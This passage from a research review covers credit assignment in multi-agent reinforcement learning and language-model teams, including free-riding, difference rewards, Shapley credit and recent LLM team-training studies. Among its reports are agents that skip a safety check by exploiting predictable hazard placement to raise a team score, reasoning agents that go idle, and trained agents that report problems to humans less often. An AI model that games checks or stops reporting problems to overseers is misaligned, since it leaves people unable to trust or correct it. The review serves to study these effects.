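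These results support the idea that a shared reward encourages a division of labour. They give less support to the claim that teamwork depends on a shared reward, because three predators did about equally well under either reward. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that the walls of the arena helped, since even predators acting for themselves could use a wall and one another's movements to block the prey. Grupen's field has no walls, which may be why individual reward failed there. Tsutsui and colleagues did not measure fairness, but every predator in the shared condition was rewarded, including the blocker.

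*FairTest* uses a different standard to measure how evenly rewards are distributed among three predators in a chase. Each predator's reward at every step is minus its distance from the prey, and an episode counts as unfair if the predators' total rewards differ by more than a set cut-off. In ordinary random runs, about 5 percent of episodes were unfair with one training algorithm and 2 percent with another. Those rates depend heavily on the cut-off, which the researchers chose so that unfair episodes would not be too frequent.

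The test also treats each episode separately, so it cannot detect whether the same predator loses every time. Because the reward depends on distance, a predator that waits far away to block an escape route scores as badly as one that has fallen behind.

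## Does sharing one reward produce agents that leave the work to others?

Sharing one reward can produce idle agents, because an agent may never learn that its own work affects the reward. Researchers call such an agent lazy. Free-riding looks similar, but a free-rider leaves work to others because it would lose more than it gains by doing the work itself. A fully shared reward removes that motive, so free-riding appears only when agents also receive individual penalties.

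### How much of the team reward reflects one agent?

Suppose the team reward is a sum of N independent contributions, R = x1 + ... + xN, and each varies between episodes with variance σ². Agent i controls only xi, but its training update uses R minus a baseline. The other N − 1 contributions therefore add noise with variance (N − 1)σ² to the update. An ordinary baseline doesn't remove this noise, because it subtracts only what the team usually earns.

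The table shows how the signal weakens. The last two rows assume that an agent's work adds exactly 1 point and that each teammate's contribution follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| | 2 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's share of the variance in the team reward (1/N) | 50% | 10% |
| Correlation between its contribution and the team reward (1/√N) | 0.71 | 0.32 |
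| Chance that an episode in which it idles outscores one in which it works | 24% | 41% |
| Episodes of each kind before the 1-point gap is twice its standard error | 8 | 72 |

Using the mean instead of the sum doesn't help, because dividing by N shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) estimates that in a team of N agents, the variance of an agent's update is a term for its own exploration plus N − 1 times a term for everyone else's. A designer therefore needs more data to keep the error constant as the team grows. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) proves that, in its model, the information a team reward carries about one agent's actions shrinks to zero as the team grows, so one large team can do worse than several smaller ones.

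Learning can be even harder when agents' contributions interact. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game in which each agent has two actions. As the number of agents grows, the probability that a sampled update points in the right direction falls exponentially, even though the variance of the update also falls.

In the additive case, the update is still correct on average. Noise slows learning, but an agent with enough data would eventually learn to work, so noise alone doesn't explain why an agent would stay idle.

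### How an agent becomes lazy

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe one reason an agent may leave the work to others. If one agent learns something useful first, a second agent's clumsy experiments get in the first agent's way and lower the team reward. Training then discourages the second agent from experimenting, so it never improves.

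Their example is a football team of two, with goals as the team reward. Suppose the better player scores from 40 percent of its shots and the weaker one from 20 percent. If the weaker player shoots half the time and otherwise passes to its teammate, the team averages 0.3 goals per chance. The weaker player's shots then have an average advantage of −0.1 and its passes +0.1. Training therefore makes it shoot less, so it gets less of the practice it needs to become a better scorer. Each update is correct for the players' current abilities, but the team may lose the chance to have two good scorers.

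Sunehag and colleagues found that training a single controller for both agents produced one active agent and one idle one. Agents that learn separately have another problem, which the paper calls spurious rewards. If an agent is standing still when a teammate it can't see scores, its update reinforces standing still.

Their remedy, value decomposition, splits the team's expected return into a part for each agent. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own actions from its own observations. Training adds the estimates together, compares the sum with the team's results and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error:

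Q(team) ≈ Q1(agent 1's history and action) + ... + QN(agent N's history and action)

The networks are trained on the team's reward, without information about which agent earned it. Each network receives information only about its own agent's surroundings, so it can predict only the rewards that those surroundings help to explain. In a game called Fetch, two agents carry items back to base, and the team earns 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. After training, each agent's estimate generally rose before its own deliveries, although the environment supplied only team rewards.

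Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven two-agent tasks, with ten training runs for each. The designs with value decomposition clearly did better than both separate learners and ordinary single controllers. In the version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, though, agents trained with value decomposition still became lazy unless they shared one network. Sharing a network prevents this kind of laziness because the idle agent learns whatever the active one learns. Grupen and colleagues also used a shared network to spread captures evenly.

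### Why free-riding needs a private cost

If every agent trains only on the team reward, an agent that idles when its work would raise that reward is making a mistake by its own measure. Suppose its work would add 5 points to the team reward. If it idles, every agent, including the idler, gets 5 points less. If the work also burns fuel and the designer subtracts 2 points for that from the team reward, idling still leaves every agent with 3 points less.

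Giving a lazy agent an accurate estimate of what its work adds would therefore correct its behavior. It would not change a free-rider, which may already have an accurate estimate of how much the team needs its work. The agents that did nothing in Xu and colleagues' version of Clean Up had no incentive to free-ride, because they trained on the group's total reward.

Free-riding becomes possible once one agent alone bears some of the burden of the work. This happens if agents train partly on individual rewards, if each robot's owner pays for its fuel, or if a prompt gives a language model a payoff of its own.

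Economists have studied this problem in human teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considers people whose individual effort nobody can observe, so their pay can depend only on what the team produces. Let Y be the team's output, ei agent i's effort, ci its cost to that agent and αi the agent's share of any extra output. Free-riding arises when

αi × ∂Y/∂ei < ci′(ei) < ∂Y/∂ei

The right-hand inequality means that a little more effort produces more than it costs, so the group would gain. The left-hand inequality means that the agent's share of what that effort produces is less than the effort's cost.

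Suppose three agents split their output equally, and each can do a job that produces 12 but subtracts 6 from the worker's own total. If all three work, each receives 12 and ends up with 6. An agent that stops working still receives a third of the remaining 24, so it ends up with 8. Stopping is better for each agent whatever the others do, so all three stop and each ends up with nothing. Larger teams make this worse, because a worker gets back a smaller share of what it produces. With ten agents, it would get back only 1.2 of the 12.

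Unequal shares do not solve the problem. Border (2004) proves in *Moral hazard in teams* that no rule for dividing the whole output can make everyone choose the efficient effort. When output falls, nobody knows who slacked, so each person's pay has to fall by enough to deter that person from slacking. In the example, these cuts would have to total at least 18 when one agent stops. But output falls by only 12, and because the team must pay out everything it produces, total pay also falls by only 12.

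The proof fails if the team can throw money away or give it to an outsider. For example, each agent could receive 7 if output reaches 36, and nothing otherwise. Working then leaves an agent 1 better off than stopping, provided the other two work. If neither of the others works, an agent gains nothing by working alone, so it is also stable for all three to idle. An outsider keeps the remaining 15, more than the workers' combined net gain of 3. Holmstrom sees this as a reason for firms to have owners who are separate from the workers.

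Training rewards avoid the constraint more easily, because a designer can give every agent the full reward without having to divide a sum of money. If the team's net gain is 18, all three agents can train on a reward of 18. Each then has a full stake in the result, which Holmstrom's workers could not all have at once. The designer still has to decide who receives the actual output.

### Language models with a costly safety check

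*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) introduces the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, a text game built around Holmstrom's inequality. Each of two agents must choose an option for its own case. The agent can see each option's value, but one option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, the other agent must pay a fee and give up an easy question of its own, worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds only if both agents choose their best safe option.

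One experiment isolated the incentive by scripting the partner's behaviour, so that the team succeeded if the tested model made the check and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 point in total, of which the model received a share α. If the fee is k, checking earns α and costs 0.35 + k, so a model that cares only about its own payoff should check when

α > 0.35 + k

At a fee of 0.10, the model gains from checking only if it receives more than 45 percent of the team's point. With a smaller share, the check still benefits the pair, which gives up 0.45 and gains 1.

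Three models switched close to the predicted boundary, with average errors across nine fees of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Nemotron checked in none of 405 decisions when it would lose 0.05 by checking, and in 404 of 405 when it would gain 0.05.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5 made the check more than half the time at every setting, so they had no boundary to measure. When checking left the model worse off, Fable still checked in 97.9 percent of decisions and Opus in 46.3 percent, despite Opus's small boundary error. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and their written reasoning sometimes prioritized preventing the other agent's unsafe choice. A language model with an incentive to free-ride therefore will not necessarily do so.

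A model's behaviour in one version of the game also does not carry over to another. When Fable played the full game with a fee of 0.10 and an unscripted partner, it made the check only 26.7 percent of the time, and its team never succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol had followed its own payoff closely in the scripted test, but in this setting it always made the check and its team always succeeded.

Malenfant then used an automatic method to rewrite the models' prompts to raise the game's score, which adds points for team success and subtracts points for checks. Muse's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while its use of the safety check fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. In the standard game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The new prompts instructed the model to avoid that option and take the next best, which made the check unnecessary.

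When Malenfant kept the prompts fixed and removed this pattern, team success fell to 12.5 percent. It fell to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one. Both versions were solvable, since Muse with its original prompt scored 89.1 percent on the first and 100 percent on the second.

Neither agent was relying on the other to make the check, so this wasn't free-riding. While hazards stayed in their usual places, skipping the check saved everyone the fee and did no harm. But the team score didn't show whether a team had looked for hazards or had learned where they usually were. Under one of its three optimised prompts, Opus made the check every time, and its success stayed at 100 percent in all versions of the game. Under the other two, it scored just as well in the standard game but failed in the altered ones.

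### Estimating what each agent contributed

A difference reward removes teammates' noise by comparing the team's result with what it would have been without the agent's action:

Di = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by a default)

Here G is the team reward. If G is the sum of the agents' contributions, the teammates' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, leaving agent i's contribution minus the default's.

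Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested an early version of difference rewards. They called it "wonderful life" utility, after the film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. In their test, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, and a night produced the most reward when six agents came. Agents trained on the team reward eventually found the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as agents trained on difference rewards.

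Computing a difference reward usually requires a simulator that can rerun events with one action changed, and someone has to choose the default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both requirements with a method called COMA. During training, one network (the critic) takes the whole situation as input and estimates the team's return for any combination of actions. COMA computes a baseline for each agent by holding the teammates' actions fixed and averaging the critic's estimates over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by their probability under its policy.

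Suppose the critic estimates a team return of 20 if a soldier attacks and 14 if it retreats, given what its comrades are doing. If the soldier's policy chooses each action half the time, its baseline is 17, so attacking has an advantage of +3 and retreating has an advantage of −3. If the comrades had acted better and raised both estimates by 100, the advantages would still be +3 and −3.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with three to five units on a side. Its win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than that of an otherwise similar method that used the same baseline for every agent. With five marines, for example, COMA won 81 percent of battles, compared with 71 percent for the other method.

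The Shapley value also counts what an agent adds to smaller teams. Suppose A can earn 6 alone, B can earn 3, and C can earn 0. A and B together earn 12, A and C earn 9, B and C earn 6, and all three earn 18. The table shows what each agent adds in each of the six orders of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 9 | 3 | 6 |
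| B, C, A | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The Shapley values add up to 18, so they could be used to divide the proceeds. The difference rewards here, with absence as the default, are 12, 9 and 6. These add up to 27, more than the team has, because each one counts gains that also depend on the other agents. But the Shapley value takes much more computation, because ten agents can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) is one attempt to use it in multi-agent learning.

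Training each agent to raise its own Shapley value can also hurt the team. Suppose A could work in a way that raises its solo earnings from 6 to 12 but lowers the full team's from 18 to 17, and changes nothing else. A comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third, so its Shapley value gains 2 and loses 0.33, a net rise of 1.67. A difference reward would fall by 1 and discourage the change.

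Researchers have since adapted counterfactual credit to teams of language models, as in *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026).

### Do teams need these methods?

Some teams learn well from the team reward alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common single-agent method, without a special mechanism for dividing credit. They compared it with several specialised methods, including QMix, a form of value decomposition that uses a learned function instead of a plain sum to combine the agents' estimates.

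PPO did at least as well as QMix in most of 23 StarCraft battles. In a battle with 27 allied units, the best version of PPO won 93.8 percent of games and QMix won 39.1 percent, although RODE, another specialised method, won 96.8 percent. In a football task with three attackers, PPO succeeded 88 percent of the time and QMix did 8 percent of the time. PPO also scored slightly higher than plain value decomposition in five-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game, averaging 23.0 against 21.3.

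These results seem to conflict with the noise calculation, which predicts serious trouble for 27 agents. This may be partly because Yu and colleagues gave identical agents one shared network in nearly all their tasks, so each episode supplies N updates to the same network. In the additive example, averaging those updates roughly offsets the extra noise from having N agents. This wouldn't help agents that need separate networks. A high win rate also doesn't show that every unit was useful, since a team can win with an idle member.

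*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) ranks QPLEX, a value decomposition method, and the team version of PPO among the most consistent methods. But it also finds that value decomposition tends to settle on poorer policies as the number of agents grows.

All these approaches can fail even with two agents. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) put two agents in a small grid with one key and a locked door for each agent. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if they open both doors. To earn the shared reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Malenfant and Richards call this a hidden gift because the other agent can't tell whether somebody left the key or it was there all along.

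Agents trained with COMA, value decomposition, QMix or PPO all opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Those trained with the team version of PPO learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key, and those trained with value decomposition or QMix stopped dropping it. When each agent could also see its own previous action, agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method began to succeed, though unreliably, while those trained with the specialised methods still failed. Malenfant and Richards then added a correction term to the basic method's updates, based on earlier work on agents that account for one another's learning, and the agents opened both doors more reliably.

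An agent gains nothing by keeping the key, and dropping it could have earned another point. Keeping it looks selfish, but the agent hasn't learned that dropping the key can lead to a reward. Its partner loses more, because the partner earns nothing while the first agent has at least opened a door.

### Accurate credit can still leave an agent with nothing

Difference rewards change how quickly agents learn, but not their goal. The second term in Di does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in its action alters Di and the team reward by the same amount. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, state this as a general property of such rewards. COMA's baseline also leaves the goal unchanged, because Foerster and colleagues prove that it contributes zero to the update on average, so training still moves the agents towards a higher team return.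 Neither method includes a term for who receives that return.

In the small version of Clean Up, one agent cleans, the other harvests, and the harvester gets all 10 apples. Without the cleaner there would be no apples, so the cleaner's difference reward is 10. It gets full credit for its work but no apples. Accurate credit would make it clean more reliably.

Better credit assignment can even make an agent lose out sooner. When the two delivery robots share ten charges, the slow robot delivers one parcel with a charge that the fast one could have used to deliver three. If the default is to leave the charge to the fast robot, the slow robot's difference reward for taking it is 1 − 3 = −2. The slow robot would soon learn from an exact difference reward to take no charges, whereas with a noisy team reward it might go on taking them for a long time.

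Foerster and colleagues criticize individual rewards because they "often fail to encourage individual agents to sacrifice for the greater good." One of Sunehag and colleagues' tasks, Checkers, calls for this kind of sacrifice. Lemons stand between two agents and some apples. The first agent scores 10 for the team with each apple and −10 with each lemon, while the second scores 1 and −1. The team does best if the second agent eats the lemons in the way and leaves the apples to the first. If the first eats ten apples and the second eats three lemons, their entries in the reward vector are 100 and −3. Sharing the apples equally would change the entries to 50 and 2, but the total would drop from 97 to 52.

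The bar experiment produced a more extreme division. In a typical run, the agents trained on difference rewards put six people on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. If the people attending split each night's reward equally, 36 agents would get about 0.37 each and the 132 almost nothing. This still gave a higher total than spreading everyone evenly over the week, which would give each agent about 0.02. Taking turns on the uncrowded nights would give everyone an average of 0.08 without lowering the total, but the difference reward does not favour taking turns.

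A designer could instead divide the proceeds after the work is done, using estimates of each agent's contribution. Under the Shapley value, the cleaner and the harvester would get five apples each, since neither can produce any alone. The slow robot would get credit for five of the 30 parcels even if it delivered none, because it could have delivered ten with all the charges to itself. Its difference reward for being on the team would be zero, since the fast robot delivers 30 parcels with or without it. To choose between the two methods, the designer has to decide whether an agent deserves anything for work it could have done but the team did not need.

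## What happens when language models are trained as a team on one reward?

Language models trained on one team reward can learn to divide up work, check one another's output and finish long tasks sooner. But the reward gives an agent that did nothing useful as much credit as the one that solved the problem. In one kind of two-agent team, one agent almost stopped contributing. Most experiments report only the team's results, so there is little evidence about how the agents shared the work or the gains.

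### One advantage for every token

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each agent in the team has its own transcript, which contains its instructions, the messages and tool results it receives, and the text it writes. The team gets one score for each attempt at a task. Training compares the scores of several attempts to turn each score into an advantage, as in MAGRPO, and applies that advantage to every token the agents wrote in that attempt.

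Suppose three agents write a program together, and it passes its tests in two attempts out of four. Each agent gets an advantage of +1 for the successful attempts and −1 for the failed ones. In one successful attempt, the first agent wrote good code, the second added a bug and the third removed it. Training makes everything the three agents wrote more likely, including the bug. In a failed attempt, training makes good code less likely if a teammate later broke it. These errors tend to cancel only over many attempts.

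The agents in these teams are often copies of one model that differ only in their instructions and transcripts. In that case, training can't leave one network idle while the others improve, but it can teach the model to do little whenever it plays a particular role. Since the same network plays all the roles, treating one role badly in a run also doesn't put any one network at a lasting disadvantage to the others. Unequal treatment matters more when an agent acts for someone outside the team, such as a client whose request it handles.

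### When one of two agents stops contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, an existing method that trains one model to solve mathematics problems in two roles. A planning agent breaks the problem down and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. They take turns, and training uses only the score for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank, or copied or summarised the planner's text, so the planner did nearly all the work.

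To measure this, the researchers blocked the model's access to one agent's message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change means that the message had little influence. Both roles had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell markedly with ReMA. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, went from 75.0 to 74.4 percent. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised it to 75.6 percent but did not fully restore the reasoning agent's influence. (A difference of 0.6 points is only three problems, so the change in influence is the more telling result.)

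A shared reward is only part of the explanation. ReMA's training formula also divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. Suppose two correct attempts begin the same way and are otherwise alike, but one takes two turns and the other takes six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the reply that led to the short attempt three times as strongly. Zhang and colleagues found that early in training, attempts with a lazy agent took fewer turns, so the formula would favour them.

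They also write that when both attempts fail, the formula favours short attempts because it penalises them less. Their mathematics implies the opposite, since a penalty divided by two is larger than the same penalty divided by six. The formula therefore favours short successes and long failures, and it encourages laziness only if the first effect outweighs the second.

Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. The researchers' full method, Dr. MAMR, also rewards messages that influence what follows, and it rewards the reasoning agent for discarding earlier work when a fresh start helps. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution because a misleading message can be very influential. The method still scores the final answer, which should discourage such messages.

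Another team proposed a remedy that measures contribution more directly. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* introduces CCPO, a version of the counterfactual credit described earlier. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. CCPO also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's help, and credits the Thinker with the difference. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, there are four cases:

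| Solver alone | Solver with Thinker | Thinker's reward if shared | Thinker's credit under CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

In the second row, a shared reward encourages free-riding because the Thinker gets full credit for an answer the Solver could have found alone. In the last row, CCPO penalises the Thinker for misleading the Solver. The Solver can't be treated in the same way, because without it there would be no answer, so its reward combines the results with and without the Thinker.

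Four models trained with GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at a task, each scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher on MATH500 with CCPO than with a shared reward. Other results were less consistent. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, one model scored 35 percent with CCPO and 20 percent with a shared reward, while another scored 45 percent with CCPO and 57.5 percent with a shared reward. With a different training algorithm, one model scored 84.4 percent on MATH500 with CCPO, compared with 87.0 percent with a shared reward. CCPO also used more computation because it needs the Solver's separate answers. Higher accuracy alone doesn't prove that the Thinker became less lazy.

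### Paying a member for wrong claims

Credit is easier to trace when each agent submits its own list of findings. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained groups of four copies of a small model to find contradictions planted in software documentation. Each agent submitted pairs of passages that it thought conflicted, and the group's answer combined all of these pairs.

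An example with a group of three illustrates three ways of assigning credit. There are four contradictions to find, each correct claim adds 0.25 to the score, and each wrong one subtracts 0.0625. The group finds two contradictions, A and B, and makes four wrong claims, so its score is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

| Member's claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
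| A and one wrong claim | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Three wrong claims | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |
| Sum | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

The team reward gives the third member as much as the first, although the group would have scored 0.188 more without the third member. The Shapley value splits the credit for A between the two members who found it and penalises each member for their own wrong claims. Rewarding each member's own success also penalises the third member, but it counts A twice, so members have no reason to avoid duplicating one another's work.

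The training experiment used a different score, called F1, which combines recall (the percentage of planted contradictions that the group found) with precision (the percentage of its claims that were right). He and colleagues trained agents for 40 steps under each rule and tested groups of four on new documentation:

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 |
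| Own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Team reward | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 |

Under both the individual and the team reward, agents submitted more claims and their precision fell sharply. An extra claim raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so an agent with an F1 of 8 percent gains from any claim with more than a 4 percent chance of being right. When every agent submits such unlikely claims, the joint list fills with errors. Agents trained on the individual reward more than doubled their F1 when tested alone, but groups of them did worse than groups of untrained agents.

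Under the team reward, weak credit assignment probably contributed to the low precision too, since a wrong claim lowers every member's reward equally.

The advantage of Shapley credit was smaller in groups of eight. Groups trained with it had an F1 of 20.1, compared with 19.5 for untrained groups and 15.8 for groups trained on the team reward. The rule in these experiments also combined Shapley credit with the team's score, which made up a quarter of each agent's credit. Half of any positive share went to teammates whose messages the agent had cited.

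Shapley credit is fair in that it rewards contribution. In the purely theoretical paper *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) call a similar scheme fair because agents who contribute equally get equal credit and those who make no difference get none. Neither scheme is designed to equalise outcomes, so an agent with a harder share of the documentation could do its best and still get little credit.

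### Avalon-M1 learns without individual credit

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger teams could learn without an estimate of each agent's contribution. The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. One copy acts as chief executive (CEO), plans the work and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read the others' full transcripts.

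Training covered 147 environments, including software projects, scientific research, finance and games. In many of them, a particular agent's action earned the reward, so agents could have been rewarded individually. Instead, training added up all the agents' rewards and gave all their tokens the same advantage. It also penalized faulty tool calls and hiring fewer specialists than allowed, but it did not reward an agent's own contribution.

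A shared reward alone gives a team no reason to work in parallel if one agent could earn as much by working longer. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each run at a time limit and counted only what the team had earned by then. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training.

Moonshot AI made credit assignment easier in Kimi K2.5, another system that can run many agents, by training only the agent that assigns the work. Zarov and colleagues instead trained every agent and relied on large numbers of attempts, with each update drawing on about 14,400 runs by the end.

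After 200 updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks, across single agents and teams of three sizes, had risen from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. The trained model also did better on most of these benchmarks with up to eight specialists than alone, by 3.6 points on average. On a test of olympiad-level proofs, it scored 39.0 percent with a team and 23.8 alone. Coding was an exception. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the model scored 41.6 percent with a team and 48.3 alone.

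Most of the team's advantage came from using more computation. On the benchmarks where the team had done better, a single agent recovered about four-fifths of the gain when it had to write as many tokens as the team. Eight agents working separately, with another copy choosing the best answer, did about as well as the team on average. But the team needed only about a third of the single agent's time and a little over half the separate agents' time.

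The experiment therefore shows that a team can learn useful behaviour without individual credit. It is unknown whether individual credit would have worked better, because Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with it.

### More offers of help, and an uneven division of work

The agents' roles changed during training. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as leads rose from about 1 to 11 percent. A lead wrote much of the program itself and made twice as many tool calls for production as other specialists. It spent 6.5 percent of its calls on coordination, compared with 31 percent for the others. The share of team runs in which one agent reviewed another's work also rose, from 40 to 67 percent.

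The agents did different kinds and amounts of work, but every agent received the same advantage. At the end of a run, the CEO had to write a review of each specialist and score it from 0 to 10, but those scores did not change the specialist's reward.

Output per specialist also fell as teams grew. The number of lines of code rose roughly with the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so eight specialists together wrote about 2.3 times as much as one, or less than a third as much each. This drop is not clear evidence of free-riding, because many of the tasks had a fixed specification, which limits how much code a team needs. On more open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, which means about four times as much code from eight specialists as from one. The CEO's own contribution also makes output appear to grow more slowly with the number of specialists.

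Zarov and colleagues then counted the team runs in which at least one specialist planned or offered to help a teammate. The share of such runs rose from 10 percent at the start of training to nearly 60 percent near the end. Late in training, for example, a specialist working on football betting noticed that the shared folder contained no prediction model, asked the teammate responsible how the work was going, and offered to help.

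A shared reward is a plausible cause, because each agent earns as much reward from a teammate's progress as from its own. But the time limit more than doubled during training, and a longer run gives specialists more opportunities to make at least one offer. The measure also counts plans and offers, whether or not any help followed. Comparing these agents with agents trained on individual rewards for the same length of time would help separate these explanations.

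### Cooperation in games with a private cost

If team training made the model generally more cooperative, it should also cooperate in situations it did not train on. Zarov and colleagues tested this with several games, using versions of the model saved between steps 50 and 200 of training.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of its money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping its own money. Average contributions rose from 49 percent at step 50 to 81 percent at step 100, then fell to 31 percent at step 150. They had recovered to between 50 and 53 percent in steps 186 to 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94 to 97 percent throughout.

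Contributions fell sharply from 81 percent, but at step 200 they were about the same as at step 50. A clearer change came at the end of each game. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the last round in 71 percent of runs, compared with 23 percent at step 100. This makes sense for players who give to encourage others to give later, because no rounds follow the last one.

The stag hunt tests trust, because players lose nothing by cooperating if enough others do the same. Eight players each choose to hunt a stag, which takes at least six hunters, or a hare, which guarantees four tokens (the game's money). The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent over training. The group cooperated successfully in an average of 2.97 of three rounds at first and 1.47 later.

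If each player had independently chosen the stag 56 percent of the time, at least six would have done so in about 24 percent of rounds. At least six actually did so in about half of the rounds, so some groups probably kept hunting together while others gave up. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed tokens more and more often, but not self-interest. After a hunt with only four participants, one agent reasoned that another was unlikely to attract six.

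Another test divided eight agents into two teams. Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, give them to a fund shared by all eight, or spend them against the other team. The share spent against the other team fell from 56 percent at step 50 to about 2 percent at steps 150 to 165, then rose to between 10 and 12 percent. Agents mostly kept the tokens they stopped spending this way or gave them to their own team. They never put more than 1 percent into the shared fund, so the drop in hostility did not lead to more generosity toward the other team.

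In the self-sacrifice scenario, a crew of eight had enough air for only six. Two had to leave, which meant almost certain death. In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough agents left in time. At step 50, more agents left than needed to, causing an average of 0.73 unnecessary deaths per run. By steps 186 to 190, the average number of survivors had risen from 5.23 to 5.60.

The number of survivors does not determine who should die, so some crews drew lots. Each member had an equal chance of being chosen, but nothing forced the chosen agents to leave. They left 61 percent of the time at step 50, 77 percent at step 170 and 68 percent at step 200. In two of the 30 runs at step 200, most of the chosen agents refused to go, nobody took their place, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

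Team training may teach agents to sacrifice their own reward whenever the group gains more than they lose, and they may keep doing so when no reward is shared. Avalon-M1's results neither confirm nor refute this hypothesis, since compliance with the lottery was not significantly higher at step 200 than at step 50.

In separate tests of oversight, the agents kept refusing to take harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they reported problems to humans less, and the decline lasted.

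All these changes happened during training on a team reward, but the reward may not have caused them. Each agent's reasoning also grew longer, from about 700 to 1,100 words in the stag hunt, which could also explain the changes. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a matched single agent for comparison, and the earliest version they tested had already been through 50 steps of team training.

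### A cooperative agent with a selfish partner

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model to play a two-player game called Trust-and-Split. They compared training on an individual reward with training on the sum of both players' rewards.

The players divide ten coins over several rounds. In each round, hidden rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values a coin at 10 points and which values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then requests a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

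Agents trained on their own reward learned to tell the truth about their hands and then request everything. Each got five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Agents trained on the sum learned to let the player who valued the coins more take all ten. That is worth 100 points to one and nothing to the other, so over many rounds each gets about 50. Piche and colleagues also paired the two kinds of agent with each other:

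| Training rewards of the two players | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Own and own | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum and sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum and own | 17.5 | 50.6 |

An agent trained on the sum of both agents' rewards did very well with a partner like itself, but with a selfish partner it did worse than a selfish agent would have. The selfish partner got slightly more than it would have from mutual cooperation. A team reward trains an agent to treat its partner's gains as equal to its own, so the agent may give away its owner's money if its partner works for someone else after training.

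The equal averages of 49.9 also depend on the design of the game. Cooperation gives one player everything in each round, and the returns even out only because both players are equally likely to have the better hand. If the same player valued the coins more in every round, a policy that maximised the sum would give returns of (100, 0), while two selfish players would get (50, 5). Maximising the sum would nearly double the total but reduce the second player's return from 5 to 0.

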